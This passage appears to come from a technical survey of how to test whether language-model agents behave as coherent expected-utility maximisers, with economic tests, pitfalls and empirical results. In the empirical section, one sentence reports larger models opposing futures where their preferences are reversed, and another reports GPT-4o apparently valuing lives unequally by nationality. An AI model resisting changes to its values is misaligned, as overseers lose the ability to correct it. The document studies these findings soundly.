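On each occasion, the system could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left over. It has therefore revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, and no utility function can represent both preferences.

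The theorem also turns the search for a utility function into a set of linear inequalities. For every pair of purchases s and t, there must be utilities u and positive weights λ such that

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ · pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

In the example, these require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures how serious the violation is. We count a comparison only if the other bundle would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent, and the index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here each bundle costs 8 at the other's prices. The contradiction disappears at e = 0.8 but remains at any higher e, so the index is 0.8.

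Andrews notes that economists have criticised common readings of the index, so it may be wrong to conclude that the agent wasted a fifth of its money. An alternative is to measure how much an exploiter could earn from the agent. The exploiter could buy (4, 2) for 8 at the first prices and sell it to the agent for 10 at the second, then buy (2, 4) for 8 at the second prices and sell it to the agent for 10 at the first. The exploiter would earn 4 from the agent's total spending of 20. This measure is positive exactly when the purchases violate GARP, but it can jump when the agent's choices change slightly.

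The cost-efficiency index can equal 1 even when there is a violation. Suppose the agent buys (5, 5) at prices (1, 1), where (6, 4) costs the same, and then buys (6, 4) at prices (2, 1), where (6, 4) costs 16 and (5, 5) costs 15. These choices contradict each other only because the two bundles cost exactly the same at the first prices, so the contradiction disappears at any e below 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, the agent always spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and income in that question.

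### Beliefs and utilities together

An agent can have coherent credences and pass Afriat's test without combining its beliefs and utilities as the expected-utility model requires. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test of whether an agent combines them that way. The agent divides a budget among tickets that each pay out in one state of the world. For example, a punctuality ticket might pay $10 if X's supplier is on time, and a lateness ticket $10 if it is late.

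| Round | Price of punctuality ticket | Price of lateness ticket | Budget | Tickets bought | Pays if on time | Pays if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $5 | 2 punctuality, 1 lateness | $20 | $10 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | $20 | 4 punctuality, 8 lateness | $40 | $80 |

These purchases pass Afriat's test, since the agent couldn't have afforded the second set of tickets in round 1. But no single credence fits them, assuming that an extra dollar is never worth more to the agent when it is richer. In round 1, the agent chose a higher payout for the supplier being on time than for it being late, though the on-time ticket cost twice as much, so it must think punctuality at least twice as likely as lateness. By the same reasoning, in round 2 it must think lateness at least twice as likely.

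In general, let xₜ(s) be the agent's payout in state s of round t, and let pₜ(s) be the price of a dollar in that state. The tester lists pairs of payouts with the larger one on the left, xₜ(s) > xᵣ(q), choosing them so that each state appears equally often on the left and on the right, and so does each round. The purchases fit the expected-utility model if and only if every such list satisfies

Π pₜ(s) / pᵣ(q) ≤ 1

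In the example, the list consists of $20 > $10 from round 1 and $80 > $40 from round 2. The product is (2/1) × (2/1) = 4, so the agent fails.

The reason for balancing the list is that an expected utility maximiser buys tickets until

μ(s) · u′(xₜ(s)) = λₜ · pₜ(s)

where μ(s) is its credence in state s, u′ is the value of an extra dollar at that payout, and λₜ is the value of an extra dollar of budget in round t. When the tester multiplies the price ratios, the credences cancel because the states balance, and the λs cancel because the rounds balance. Only the ratios of u′ remain, and none of them is above 1, because the payout on the left is always larger. The tester therefore doesn't have to know the agent's credences or its utilities.

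Andrews also proposes an index for this test. The tester chooses a fraction e and keeps only the pairs in which e times the larger payout exceeds the smaller one. The index is the largest e for which the purchases pass. In the example, each larger payout is twice the smaller, so the index is 0.5.

The test is demanding. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) found that most of their human subjects' choices fitted some utility function. The subjects responded to prices in the direction that the expected-utility model predicts, but too weakly to fit the model. The results were similar for students and a general sample of Americans. Andrews found no published test of this kind on a language model as of August 2026.

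An agent can fail the test without being confused. An agent that enjoys gambling can maximise expected utility and still fail, because an extra dollar is worth more to it when it is richer. The same is true of an agent that needs money more when deliveries are late. Echenique and Saito have a version of the test for the second case, and other economists have tests that allow for ambiguity aversion.

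### How a test can mislead

With few budgets, almost any buyer passes Afriat's test. Suppose a buyer with an income of 10 faces the two price lists in the earlier example and picks a random point on each budget line. Its choices are inconsistent only if each purchase would have cost less than 10 at the other prices, which is true of a third of each line. This happens one time in nine, so a random buyer passes 89% of the time, and its cost-efficiency index averages 0.98. With ten pairs of budgets like these, its chance of passing is at most 31%. Andrews raises this issue about a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which found average indices above 0.997 for GPT-3.5. He accepts that their tests had enough power for their purposes, but the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

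The order in which options are listed can make an agent look more consistent than it is. If an agent always picks the first option, and the tester always lists X before Y, Y before Z and X before Z, the agent's choices will be transitive. Presenting each pair in both orders exposes the habit, but averaging over the two orders hides it again, because every pair then comes out 50–50 and a model with equal utilities fits that perfectly. A tester should therefore report how often the order changed the answer alongside the fitted utilities.

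Averaging over roles causes similar problems. Mazeika and colleagues had one language model play various American politicians and compared the fitted utilities. The correlation was 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. Suppose the purchasing agent ranks X above Y above Z when its instructions mention costs, and Z above Y above X when they mention security. A tester who combines equal numbers of both will find a 50–50 split on every pair and wrongly conclude that the agent is indifferent. Pooling can also make transitive preferences look intransitive. If three roles had the rankings of the three company directors described earlier, their pooled choices would form a cycle, even though each role's preferences are transitive.

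The choice of questions can also hide violations. An agent that answers at random produces a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, so a quarter is the baseline for comparison. But most randomly chosen sets contain options that are far apart and easy to rank. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* instead draws its sets from options that are next to each other in the fitted ranking, where cycles are most likely. Sometimes the answers vary too little to estimate an agent's preferences. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to simulate fear, and it rejected every gamble. They could not calculate how much more it cared about losses than gains, because they needed some gambles that it accepted. A wider range of gambles might have solved the problem.

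Predicting held-out choices of the same kind doesn't show that a fitted ranking will predict other behaviour, such as how hard a system will work for the outcomes it says it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fitted rankings predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The experimenters then told models that if their work on a task won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. They compared the models' work for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, and they report a gap between the fitted utilities and behaviour.

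A tester can catch many of these problems before questioning the real system by running the whole analysis on simulated agents. The test is too weak if an agent can pass by answering at random or by always picking the first option, and too strict if an expected utility maximiser with a realistic amount of noise fails.

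## What tests of language models have found

When a language model has to choose between two listed outcomes, its choices usually fit a utility function well. The fit is worse when the options are close in value, and it can change with the wording or the role the model is playing. Models' stated probabilities often contradict one another. In the most direct test so far, the utilities that predicted models' choices did not predict how well the models worked.

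Most of the useful evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. Earlier results, such as GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores on budget choices in 2023, are out of date. Andrews cites evidence that later generations of models departed less from rational choice.

### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 18 open-weight and 5 commercial models among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also chose more decisively, and utilities fitted to some of their choices predicted the others more accurately.

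Their valuations of gambles also came closer to expected utilities, even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of particular candidates winning.

Another test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a start that leads to the good ending 70% of the time should be worth 7, and one that leads there 20% of the time should be worth 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The pattern disappeared when the experimenters substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models valued the starting situations for what would normally follow from them.

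Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the utilities from a model's internal activations. In larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. So the activations contain the information needed to rank the outcomes, but this doesn't show that the model uses it when choosing.

GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly. The ratio comes from fitting a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. If a model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives, this method turns a slight preference between countries into a large ratio. Suppose a model picks ten lives over one life from the same country only 60% of the time, and picks one Japanese life over one American life 60%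 of the time. If every option is equally noisy, the two gaps in utility are the same size, so the fitted exchange rate is ten to one. Testers should therefore report any exchange rate together with how strongly the model's choices depend on the number of lives.

GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and another sum later fitted a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Mazeika and colleagues infer that such models place considerable weight on the future. But hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent change its mind as time passes, which is a problem for the assumption of one stable utility function. For example, an agent might divide the value of any sum by 1 + 0.1n if the money arrives in n months. Offered $1,000 in 12 months or $1,200 in 15, it values them at $455 and $480, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, it values the same two payments at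 $1,000 and $923, so it takes the $1,000. A language model would reverse its choice like this only if it measures the delay from the time of the question.

Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, particularly when the preference was strong. Of the study's results, this one bears most directly on shutdown and retraining. Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

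### Reversals between similar options

A low rate of cycles among randomly chosen outcomes is little evidence about options that are close in value. Ajayi and colleagues tested close options using series of seven versions. Only 59.5% of the series passed, meaning that a better version always won at least as often as a worse one against the same statement.

When the models compared two versions of a statement directly, they picked the one intended to be better 97.3% of the time. A failed series can therefore reveal a cycle. For example, a model might pick version 4 over some other statement, that statement over version 5, and version 5 over version 4.

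The test is strict: a series fails if a better version wins even one fewer of its 20 trials than the version below it. A 40% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 40% of choices belong to cycles. The closest monotone curve still fitted the win rates well, with an average R² of 0.93. These results can be consistent with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a fitted ranking may be roughly right about options that are far apart in it but unreliable about options that are close together.

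The two studies have conflicting results on model size. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model passed most often, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024, passed 60.0% of the time, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. The table shows the six models they tested both ways. A series has a clear trend if a statistical test shows that the model's choices track the order of the versions.

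| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

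Reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models, but it lowered the share of series with a clear trend for all six. This may be because a series also passes if the model picks the same side for all seven versions. That is correct when the other statement is far better or worse than all of them, but it can also mean that the model is ignoring the differences between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and the flattest win rates, so its score may overstate how well it orders close options. It also wrote the seven versions of each statement, though human reviewers and GPT-5.5 then checked them.

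The topic also made a large difference. Among models using reasoning, 89% of series about saving lives and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. A good fit on one topic is therefore weak evidence of a good fit on another. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the results differ by topic because models reproduce the disagreements in their training data.

### Gambles and portfolios

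Tak and colleagues tested several families of models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, whatever their size. Models without reasoning violated them so often that the researchers later studied utilities only in reasoning models, mainly Qwen3-4B.

With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply between a sure sum and a gamble at the point where their average payouts were equal. Its fitted utility for money was close to a straight line, it used the stated probabilities with little distortion, and it showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. These choices fit expected utility theory very well, but they may be weak evidence about the model's preferences, because a model that treated each question as an arithmetic problem would give the same answers.

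Buchanan and Foster found something different when 12 models had to choose between investment portfolios in a single token, with no room to reason. Every model was risk-averse. The tests of consistency gave these results, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Has no cycles | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 |
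| Answers with one of the labels | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Shows no preference between labels for identical portfolios | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Keeps the same odds when a worse third portfolio is added | 0.122 (Gemma 4) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

Always answering "A" is harmless when the two portfolios are identical, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But if the portfolios differ slightly in value, the same habit can let the order on the page decide the choice.

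The effect of the third portfolio is harder to judge from the index, which measures changes in odds. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to odds changing by a factor of about 15, while Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a factor of about 1.2. But Gemma 4's odds are much more sensitive to returns. Based on Buchanan and Foster's estimates of sensitivity, the third portfolio affected Gemma 4 about as much as a change of 1.8 percentage points in expected return, compared with about 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.5 for GPT-4o. So Llama's higher score doesn't mean that an irrelevant option affects its decisions less. For all three models, a modeller should be wary of predicting a choice when the two main options are only a few points apart.

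The models' risk aversion also differed by a factor of nearly four, so a single estimate would not predict the choices of all of them. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 14% and 35%. The fitted values imply that Qwen3 8B would pick the riskier portfolio about 78% of the time and Ministral 3 8B about 34% of the time.

The Qwen models in this study were mildly risk-averse, while Qwen3-4B was close to risk-neutral in tests by Tak and colleagues. Reasoning may explain the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

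Developers can also change these preferences. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to be almost risk-neutral in one case and about half as risk-averse as before in another, and its choices closely matched both targets. Mazeika and colleagues shifted a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that its political bias fell in new scenarios too. A utility function fitted before such training may no longer describe the model afterwards.

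### Forecasts that contradict each other

Tests have found language models less coherent in their probabilities than in their preferences. Andrews surveys the evidence, giving the direction of the results but not their size. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found systematic incoherence in the probability judgements of several model families. Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast logically related events, such as an event and its negation, or two events separately and together. They found substantial inconsistencies, even in models that reasoned at length.

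Paleka and colleagues measured a violation by how much someone could improve the forecasts without knowing what will happen. For the earlier credences of 0.6 in a punctual delivery and 0.5 in a late one, changing them to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error by 0.005 whether the delivery is on time (from 0.41 to 0.405) or late (from 0.61 to 0.605). They also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, so these checks can give some warning of bad forecasts before the events happen.

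Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how language models' beliefs change. A coherent agent's credence today must equal the average of the credences it could have tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This is called the martingale property. If the purchasing agent thinks a port strike has a probability of 0.5, and would put the chance of a late delivery at 0.8 after a strike and 0.2 otherwise, its credence in a late delivery now must be 0.5. Andrews reports that Kim and colleagues found that language models' predictions violated this property under resampling, and that fine-tuning the models for self-consistency reduced the violations.

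In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a related pattern on long tasks. They gave models 499 software repairs and asked them after every action how likely they were to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models started out overconfident and became more confident on average as they worked. An agent that updates correctly from mistaken hypotheses can also drift in one direction, so this doesn't prove that the models were incoherent. But it would have been wrong to model them as if more evidence would bring their confidence closer to the truth.

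Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that an opponent could use these contradictions to make models lose money, by building Dutch books from their probabilities and money pumps from their cyclic preferences. They also reduced the problem by correcting the models' answers afterwards. A system that includes such a correction can be more coherent than the model alone, so testers should examine the whole system that the developer will deploy.

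Two studies provide some evidence that training can also make credences more coherent when incoherence reduces accuracy. Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly, but did much better after training on the predictions of a Bayesian model, including on new tasks. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for forecasting well and found that contradictions between the models' forecasts became smaller, though the reward didn't target consistency.

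Greater coherence wouldn't settle whether a model acts on a single probability distribution. In tests by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to a similar bet with unknown odds. That preference alone is consistent with a single distribution, because the model may think the unknown bet has less than a 50% chance of winning. Ruling out a single distribution would take a pair of choices like Ellsberg's.

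### Acting on stated probabilities

A model could also state coherent probabilities but not act on them. Barkan and colleagues tested this on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, using 512 different series of nine programming contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The experimenters chose the tasks so that a model would succeed half the time if it accepted every contract. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined.

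Nearly all the decisions fitted a simple rule: accept if the stated chance is above some threshold, which may depend on the profit so far. The experimenters could then calculate a utility function u from the thresholds. At the threshold p, a model with profit w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 when the model has made no profit. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.6 + 0.4 · u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is −1.5. Losing a dollar therefore lowers this model's utility 1.5 times as much as gaining one raises it. Repeating the calculation at other levels of profit gives the rest of the function. Every model's utility function rose with profit and showed risk aversion.

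Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models act roughly as expected utility maximisers, given their stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues' 2026 finding that stated probabilities did not fully explain models' choices is evidence against this conclusion. Barkan and colleagues' experiment may also overstate how well the models' decisions match their stated probabilities. The model wrote its chance of success immediately before its decision, in the same reply, so it may have made the decision match the number. The instructions also told models to decline contracts they weren't confident about, which could account for some of the risk aversion. And any model that accepts nearly every contract will automatically fit a very low threshold for accepting.

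Some models' behaviour also changed with experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, though its stated confidence had fallen much less. The experimenters attribute this to high risk aversion. Its threshold for accepting may instead have risen as it saw more failures, which a fixed utility function for profit wouldn't allow. The analysis grouped decisions by profit and not by the number of contracts seen, so a moving threshold would appear only as a slightly worse fit.

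Even if the expected-utility reading is right, a modeller needs a model's own credences to predict its decisions, and all the models were overconfident. For example, a model with a threshold of 60% accepts a contract if it assigns an 80% chance to success. A modeller who used the true chance of 50% would wrongly expect it to decline.

### Whether a preferred outcome improves a model's work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a test of whether utilities fitted to a model's choices also predict its effort. The experimenters fitted utilities for seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They used four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals of various species, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of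 held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models then judged which piece was better in each of the 8,400 pairs, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

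If the preferences had worked as incentives, the pieces written for preferred outcomes should have won well over half the time. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The experimenters ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
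| Urges the model to do well | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging the model to do well had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering it a preferred outcome had no clear effect in any. The judges' verdicts reflected measurable differences in the texts. For example, urging made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, but offering a preferred outcome made them less than two words longer.

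The experimenters checked several other explanations. Pairs of outcomes with larger gaps in utility showed no larger effect, which suggests that the gaps weren't simply too small. Urging improved the models' work, so they hadn't already been doing their best, but a preferred outcome produced no better work than the ordinary prompt used in the urging experiment. Letting the models reason, which gave them time to consider the stakes, made no difference on the essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

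Other kinds of behaviour do follow fitted or stated preferences to some extent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. According to *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

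A model judges options when a tester asks for its preferences, and it also does so when it chooses a painting, recommends a charity or refuses a request. Writing a better essay to bring about a distant result is a different kind of behaviour. Utilities fitted to the purchasing agent's choices of contract might therefore predict which supplier it will recommend to its owner, but not how hard it will negotiate for that supplier.

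The experimenters conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable if the fear is that a model will work hard to bring about what it prefers, but less reassuring if people rely on the model's advice, because a biased recommendation can do harm without extra effort from the model.

### What the null result leaves open

The experiment doesn't exclude a small effect. The interval for all tasks together reaches 53.6%, and the interval for grant summaries alone reaches 58.3%.

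The comparison between preferred and dispreferred outcomes also doesn't show, on its own, that the models weren't maximising expected utility. Suppose that doing its best raises a model's chance of winning by 10 percentage points but lowers its utility by 0.05. It should make the effort for an outcome worth 1, since the expected gain is 0.1, but not for one worth 0.2, since the expected gain is only 0.02. If the effort doesn't lower its utility, it should do its best for both. Many of the dispreferred outcomes were still good, such as saving people or animals. The comparisons with competitions that had nothing at stake are therefore stronger evidence against expected utility maximisation, because a model that valued an outcome at all should have worked harder for it than for nothing.

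The models may also have doubted the promise. If a model assigns a probability of only 0.01 to the sponsor being real, the expected gain from working for an outcome worth 1 falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The models did worse work when the sponsor would fund harmful causes, so they didn't ignore what it would fund. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes the experimenters chose, so the worse work could be a trained reaction to harmful content rather than a judgement about consequences.

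The experiment also tested only one way of pursuing an outcome, writing a better text in a single reply. A model that can act over many steps has other ways, such as choosing which tasks to do first or seeking more resources, and a null result for essays is weak evidence about those.

### Roles and newer models

The results also depend on the role or emotion that a model is prompted to simulate. Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that telling a model to be a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made its budget choices substantially less consistent. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to simulate anger, the effect was the opposite of that of fear, described earlier, and the model took more gambles, including some with a lower average payout than the sure sum.

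Inducing emotions by adding vectors to the model's internal activations produced smaller changes, and the model's choices still depended on the payouts. Both methods slightly reduced the model's compliance with the axioms, and stronger versions reduced it more. A role can therefore change a model's preferences and make them less coherent. The fitted utility function describes a model together with its instructions, so a developer who rewrites the purchasing agent's instructions should test the agent again.

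The studies also leave out newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The most recent models they tested include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1. Tests of the link between preferences and effort are the furthest behind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* includes no Claude or Gemini model, and its only OpenAI model is GPT-5.4 mini, because the experimenters left out the latest frontier models to save money.

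## How good an approximation must be for a given conclusion

Utility functions fitted to language models' choices predict most of their other choices, so using one means accepting some error. How much error is acceptable depends on the conclusion. A model of the purchasing agent could be good enough to predict which contract the agent will sign next week, but useless for showing that the agent would do no harm if it had a million plans to choose from.

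### A lead of more than twice the error

Let v(a) be the score that the agent actually gives option a, and let v̂(a) be the score in the fitted model, on the same scale. The agent's score need not be an expected utility. It can be anything the agent maximises, such as the average payout minus a charge for risk. Suppose the two scores never differ by more than e:

|v̂(a) − v(a)| ≤ e for every option a

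If the model puts a ahead of b by a lead of L, the agent's score for a is at least v̂(a) − e and its score for b is at most v̂(b) + e. Subtracting gives

v(a) − v(b) ≥ L − 2e

So if the lead is greater than 2e, the agent certainly prefers a. With more than two options, the agent is certain to choose the predicted option if it leads the runner-up by more than 2e.

For example, if the purchasing agent's credence in a punctual delivery is 0.8, the model scores X at 8 and Y at 7. X leads by 1, so the prediction is certain if e is below 0.5. If e is 0.6, the agent might score X at 7.4 and Y at 7.6, and therefore sign Y.

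Errors that affect every option equally cancel out. A model that overrates every contract by 3 still predicts every choice correctly, so the modeller only has to limit the errors in the differences between scores. If each of the model's scores is within e of the agent's own score, then even a wrongly predicted option is at most 2e worse than the agent's favourite, by the agent's own scores.

All of this assumes that the agent has a score for each option and that the scores stay the same from run to run. An agent with a preferential gap between two options has no single set of scores that covers both options.

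### Why a small average error is not enough

Testers usually report a model's average accuracy. Suppose the agent scores a thousand contracts between 0 and 8, and the model matches every score except one, giving 11 to a contract that the agent scores at 1. The average error is only 0.01, but the model predicts that the agent will sign that contract, which the agent ranks near the bottom.

This is an extreme case of a general problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimate for each option is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The top-scoring option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value,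 is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error. The truly best option's error averages zero, so the top-scoring option's error averages zero or more.

The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose all the options have the same true value, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of n such errors then averages about (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations, according to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The last two rows use this formula, and the first two are from Smith and Winkler.

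| Number of options | Average overrating of the top-scoring option |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 |

The overrating is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with evenly spaced true values. A fault in their simulation made the originally published figures too low, so the table uses their *Correction* (2007). The table gives the gaps between true values and the overrating in standard deviations of the error.

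| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overrating | Chance that the top-scoring option is the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Errors shared by all the options also do less harm than independent ones. Suppose a model is equally likely to overrate or underrate each of two equally good contracts by 1. If the errors are independent, the model overrates at least one contract 75% of the time, and it overrates the top-scoring one by 0.5 on average. If the two errors are always equal, the average overrating is zero. So misjudging the chance of a port strike that would delay every supplier distorts the ranking less than misjudging each supplier separately.

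Smith and Winkler recommend treating high estimates sceptically, by combining each one with a prior estimate. If contracts are worth 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 should come down to 8.5. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probability distributions. A firm can estimate them from years of past contracts, but nobody has such records for a kind of plan that no agent has tried.

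### Errors over a series of choices

A conclusion about a long run of behaviour may depend on many predictions all being right. The fitted utilities in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. If every choice had this chance of being predicted correctly and the errors were independent, the chance of getting 20 choices in a row right would be 0.944²⁰, or about 32%, and the chance for 50 would be about 6%. A 95% chance of getting all 20 right would require 99.7% accuracy per choice.

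A model's average accuracy can be high even if it is much less accurate on close choices than on easy ones. It could average 94.4% by being right 99% of the time on the 84% of choices where its top option has a large lead, and 70% of the time on the rest. It would then have an 82% chance of predicting 20 easy choices in a row correctly, but less than a 0.1% chance for 20 close ones. The modeller can check for this by sorting past predictions by the size of the lead and comparing their accuracy.

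The errors may not be independent either. A model that always gets the same few kinds of choice wrong can predict a long series of other choices perfectly. But an early mistake can make later ones more likely. If the agent unexpectedly signs with Y's supplier, it may build a different record and receive different offers, so the modeller will have predicted choices that never come up.

Some conclusions don't require the model to predict every choice in the series correctly. If it predicts each choice with 94.4% accuracy, it should get about 47 of 50 contracts right. That may be enough to forecast the agent's spending this year, though the model will almost certainly get at least one contract wrong.

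### Small changes and large ones

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed that the basic tools of expected utility theory still work for an agent known to violate independence, if its preferences are smooth. Preferences are smooth if a small change in a lottery's probabilities changes the agent's score for it by a nearly proportional amount. Near any lottery, the score is then approximately a weighted sum of the probabilities, which is what an expected utility is. The weights form a local utility function.

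The local utility function depends on the starting lottery, and can change when the risk changes by a large amount (Bardsley 1993, *Local utility functions*). Machina's approach can therefore accommodate the Allais choices, which compare lotteries that are far apart.

The approximation can get worse quickly for an agent that scores a lottery by its mean minus k times its variance. If k is 0.1, the agent prefers a certain 5, which scores 5, to an even chance of 0 or 12, which scores 6 − 3.6 = 2.4. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed first, and the agent gets its chosen option on heads but 40 on tails. The first option then scores about −8.1 and the second −7.7, so the agent's preference reverses, which violates the independence axiom.

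The variance is the average of x² minus the square of the mean m, so the agent's score is

V = m − k · E(x²) + k · m²

The first two terms are probability-weighted averages, and only the last one prevents V from being an expected utility. Near a lottery with mean m₀, the local approximation replaces m² with m₀² + 2m₀(m − m₀). This leaves out exactly (m − m₀)², so the approximation is too low by

k · (m − m₀)²

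Suppose the agent starts with nothing, so m₀ is 0 and the local utility function is u(x) = x − 0.1x².

| Offer | Agent's score | Local approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, variance 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mean 10, variance 50 | 5 | −5 | 10 |

The agent accepts both offers because each scores above 0, the score for doing nothing. The local model predicts the first decision correctly and the second wrongly. The second offer scores ten times as high as the first, but the model's error on it is a hundred times as large. A modeller who has tested an agent with a small budget should therefore refit the model before giving the agent a large budget.

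The true formula may not hold for large gambles either. With k at 0.1, a free lottery ticket with an even chance of 40 or nothing scores 20 − 40 = −20, so this agent would turn it down, which few developers would want.

Machina's result also doesn't apply to agents with preferential gaps, because it requires the agent to rank all the lotteries. It doesn't cover an agent with an absolute rule against some outcome either, because that agent's evaluation changes abruptly when the risk of the outcome rises from zero to one in a trillion.

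### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals, in the form of a reward function, from its behaviour. The observer has to assume a model of how the reward produces the behaviour. One common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run reward and β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions.

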